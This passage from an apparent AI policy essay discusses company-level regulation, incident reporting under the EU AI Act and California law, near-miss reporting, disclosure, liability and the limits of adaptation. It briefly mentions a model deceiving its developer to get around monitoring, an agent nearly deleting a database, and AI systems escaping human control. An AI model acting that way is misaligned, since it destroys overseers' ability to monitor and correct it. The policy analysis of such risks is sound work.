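Regulating companies instead of models would close several gaps in compute thresholds. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI each year. The company's duties would then cover all its models, including small ones and private ones it uses internally, and any improvements it adds after training. It couldn't avoid these duties by distilling a small product from a large private model. California's revenue test partly follows this approach, but it applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold.

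A duty on xAI as a company could have covered Grok's image editor regardless of how much compute went into it. But a company rule wouldn't reach the anonymous sellers of WormGPT. Companies can also comply with such rules on paper without reducing the risk, and a licence requirement might protect large companies from new competitors, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. Company rules therefore seem most useful for risks that arise inside a few large organisations.

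### Does incident reporting change behaviour?

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most others. In California, frontier developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws and notes that the EU's definition of a serious incident covers only actual harm. California's definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

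Most of the scams in Atherton's list probably fall outside both laws. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. They add that California doesn't require public disclosure either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when the data stays inside a company, outsiders can't analyse it or hold the company accountable.

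AI also has no widely used system for reporting near misses. Aviation has had one since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. An AI version could collect cases in which an agent nearly deleted a database or a safeguard failed without consequences. It should also accept reports from users. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services that found 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors.

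There is some evidence that publicity works. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. After an independent audit showed that facial analysis software made more errors for some groups than for others, the audited companies narrowed the gaps. In both cases, specific, comparable numbers embarrassed named companies.

General warnings to investors are much less effective. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the American securities filings of the companies involved. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents, and just 1% led a company to update its risk warnings with details about the product, technology or harm involved. The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms such as disinformation and concentration of power. Securities law requires companies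 to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to the public often costs the company nothing.

### What can liability add?

Liability can make such harm expensive for companies. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like these to pressure from courts, regulators and the press, not to disclosure. A few well-known cases can't show how large the effect usually is.

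Penalties don't always work quickly. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. Three years later, Atherton's list included several new cases of courts punishing lawyers for the same mistake. The rate may have fallen, since more lawyers now use AI, but the fines haven't ended the practice.

Evidence from other fields shows that who is liable for accidents can affect how often they happen. In 1994, the United States ended most manufacturer liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. If an AI developer had to pay for every misuse, a business that deploys the model might similarly take fewer precautions. Courts would do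 better to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm.

From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules are due to treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The rules exclude free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity, so they may not cover many of the add-on files that people share for image models.

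Liability also fails when nobody can find or collect from the person responsible. A fraudster abroad may be anonymous, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Compulsory insurance would help with large losses that an insurer could still cover. United States law requires it for nuclear plants but also limits how much the industry has to pay.

### When adaptation falls short

Adaptation has often been slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Governments may have only months to respond to a new AI capability, and Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several arrive together during an economic or political crisis. These short timelines are a good reason to slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, but defences still have to be ready when the delay ends.

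Some harms have no good defence, so reducing these risks depends mainly on prevention. Removing a sexual deepfake doesn't undo the humiliation of someone whose classmates have already seen it. Compensation can replace lost wages, but it can't make up for citizens' loss of political power, because they would depend on the people who took it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage may become permanent if nobody stops it early. Toner expects adaptation to work less well against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

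Adaptation also often makes potential victims pay for their own protection. A large bank can hire people to install fixes every day, but a small water company may have one technician. If both receive only advice, the bank will be safer and attackers will move to the water company. Toner wants governments to support critical infrastructure directly, and Bernardi and colleagues call for public, philanthropic and private money. A levy on large AI companies would be fairer than charging the water company's customers, though it would miss developers abroad who publish their model weights for free.

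Developers might also treat adaptation as an excuse for careless releases. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues that companies should publish advanced weights only when credible evidence shows that society can manage the risks, and that governments should invest in resilience at the same time. Moonshot's standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro was that closed models at least three months old were still better at hacking, which accounts only for how much time has passed. A regulator could instead check whether hospitals, power companies and water companies have installed the fixes defenders found in those three months, and delay the release if too many have not.
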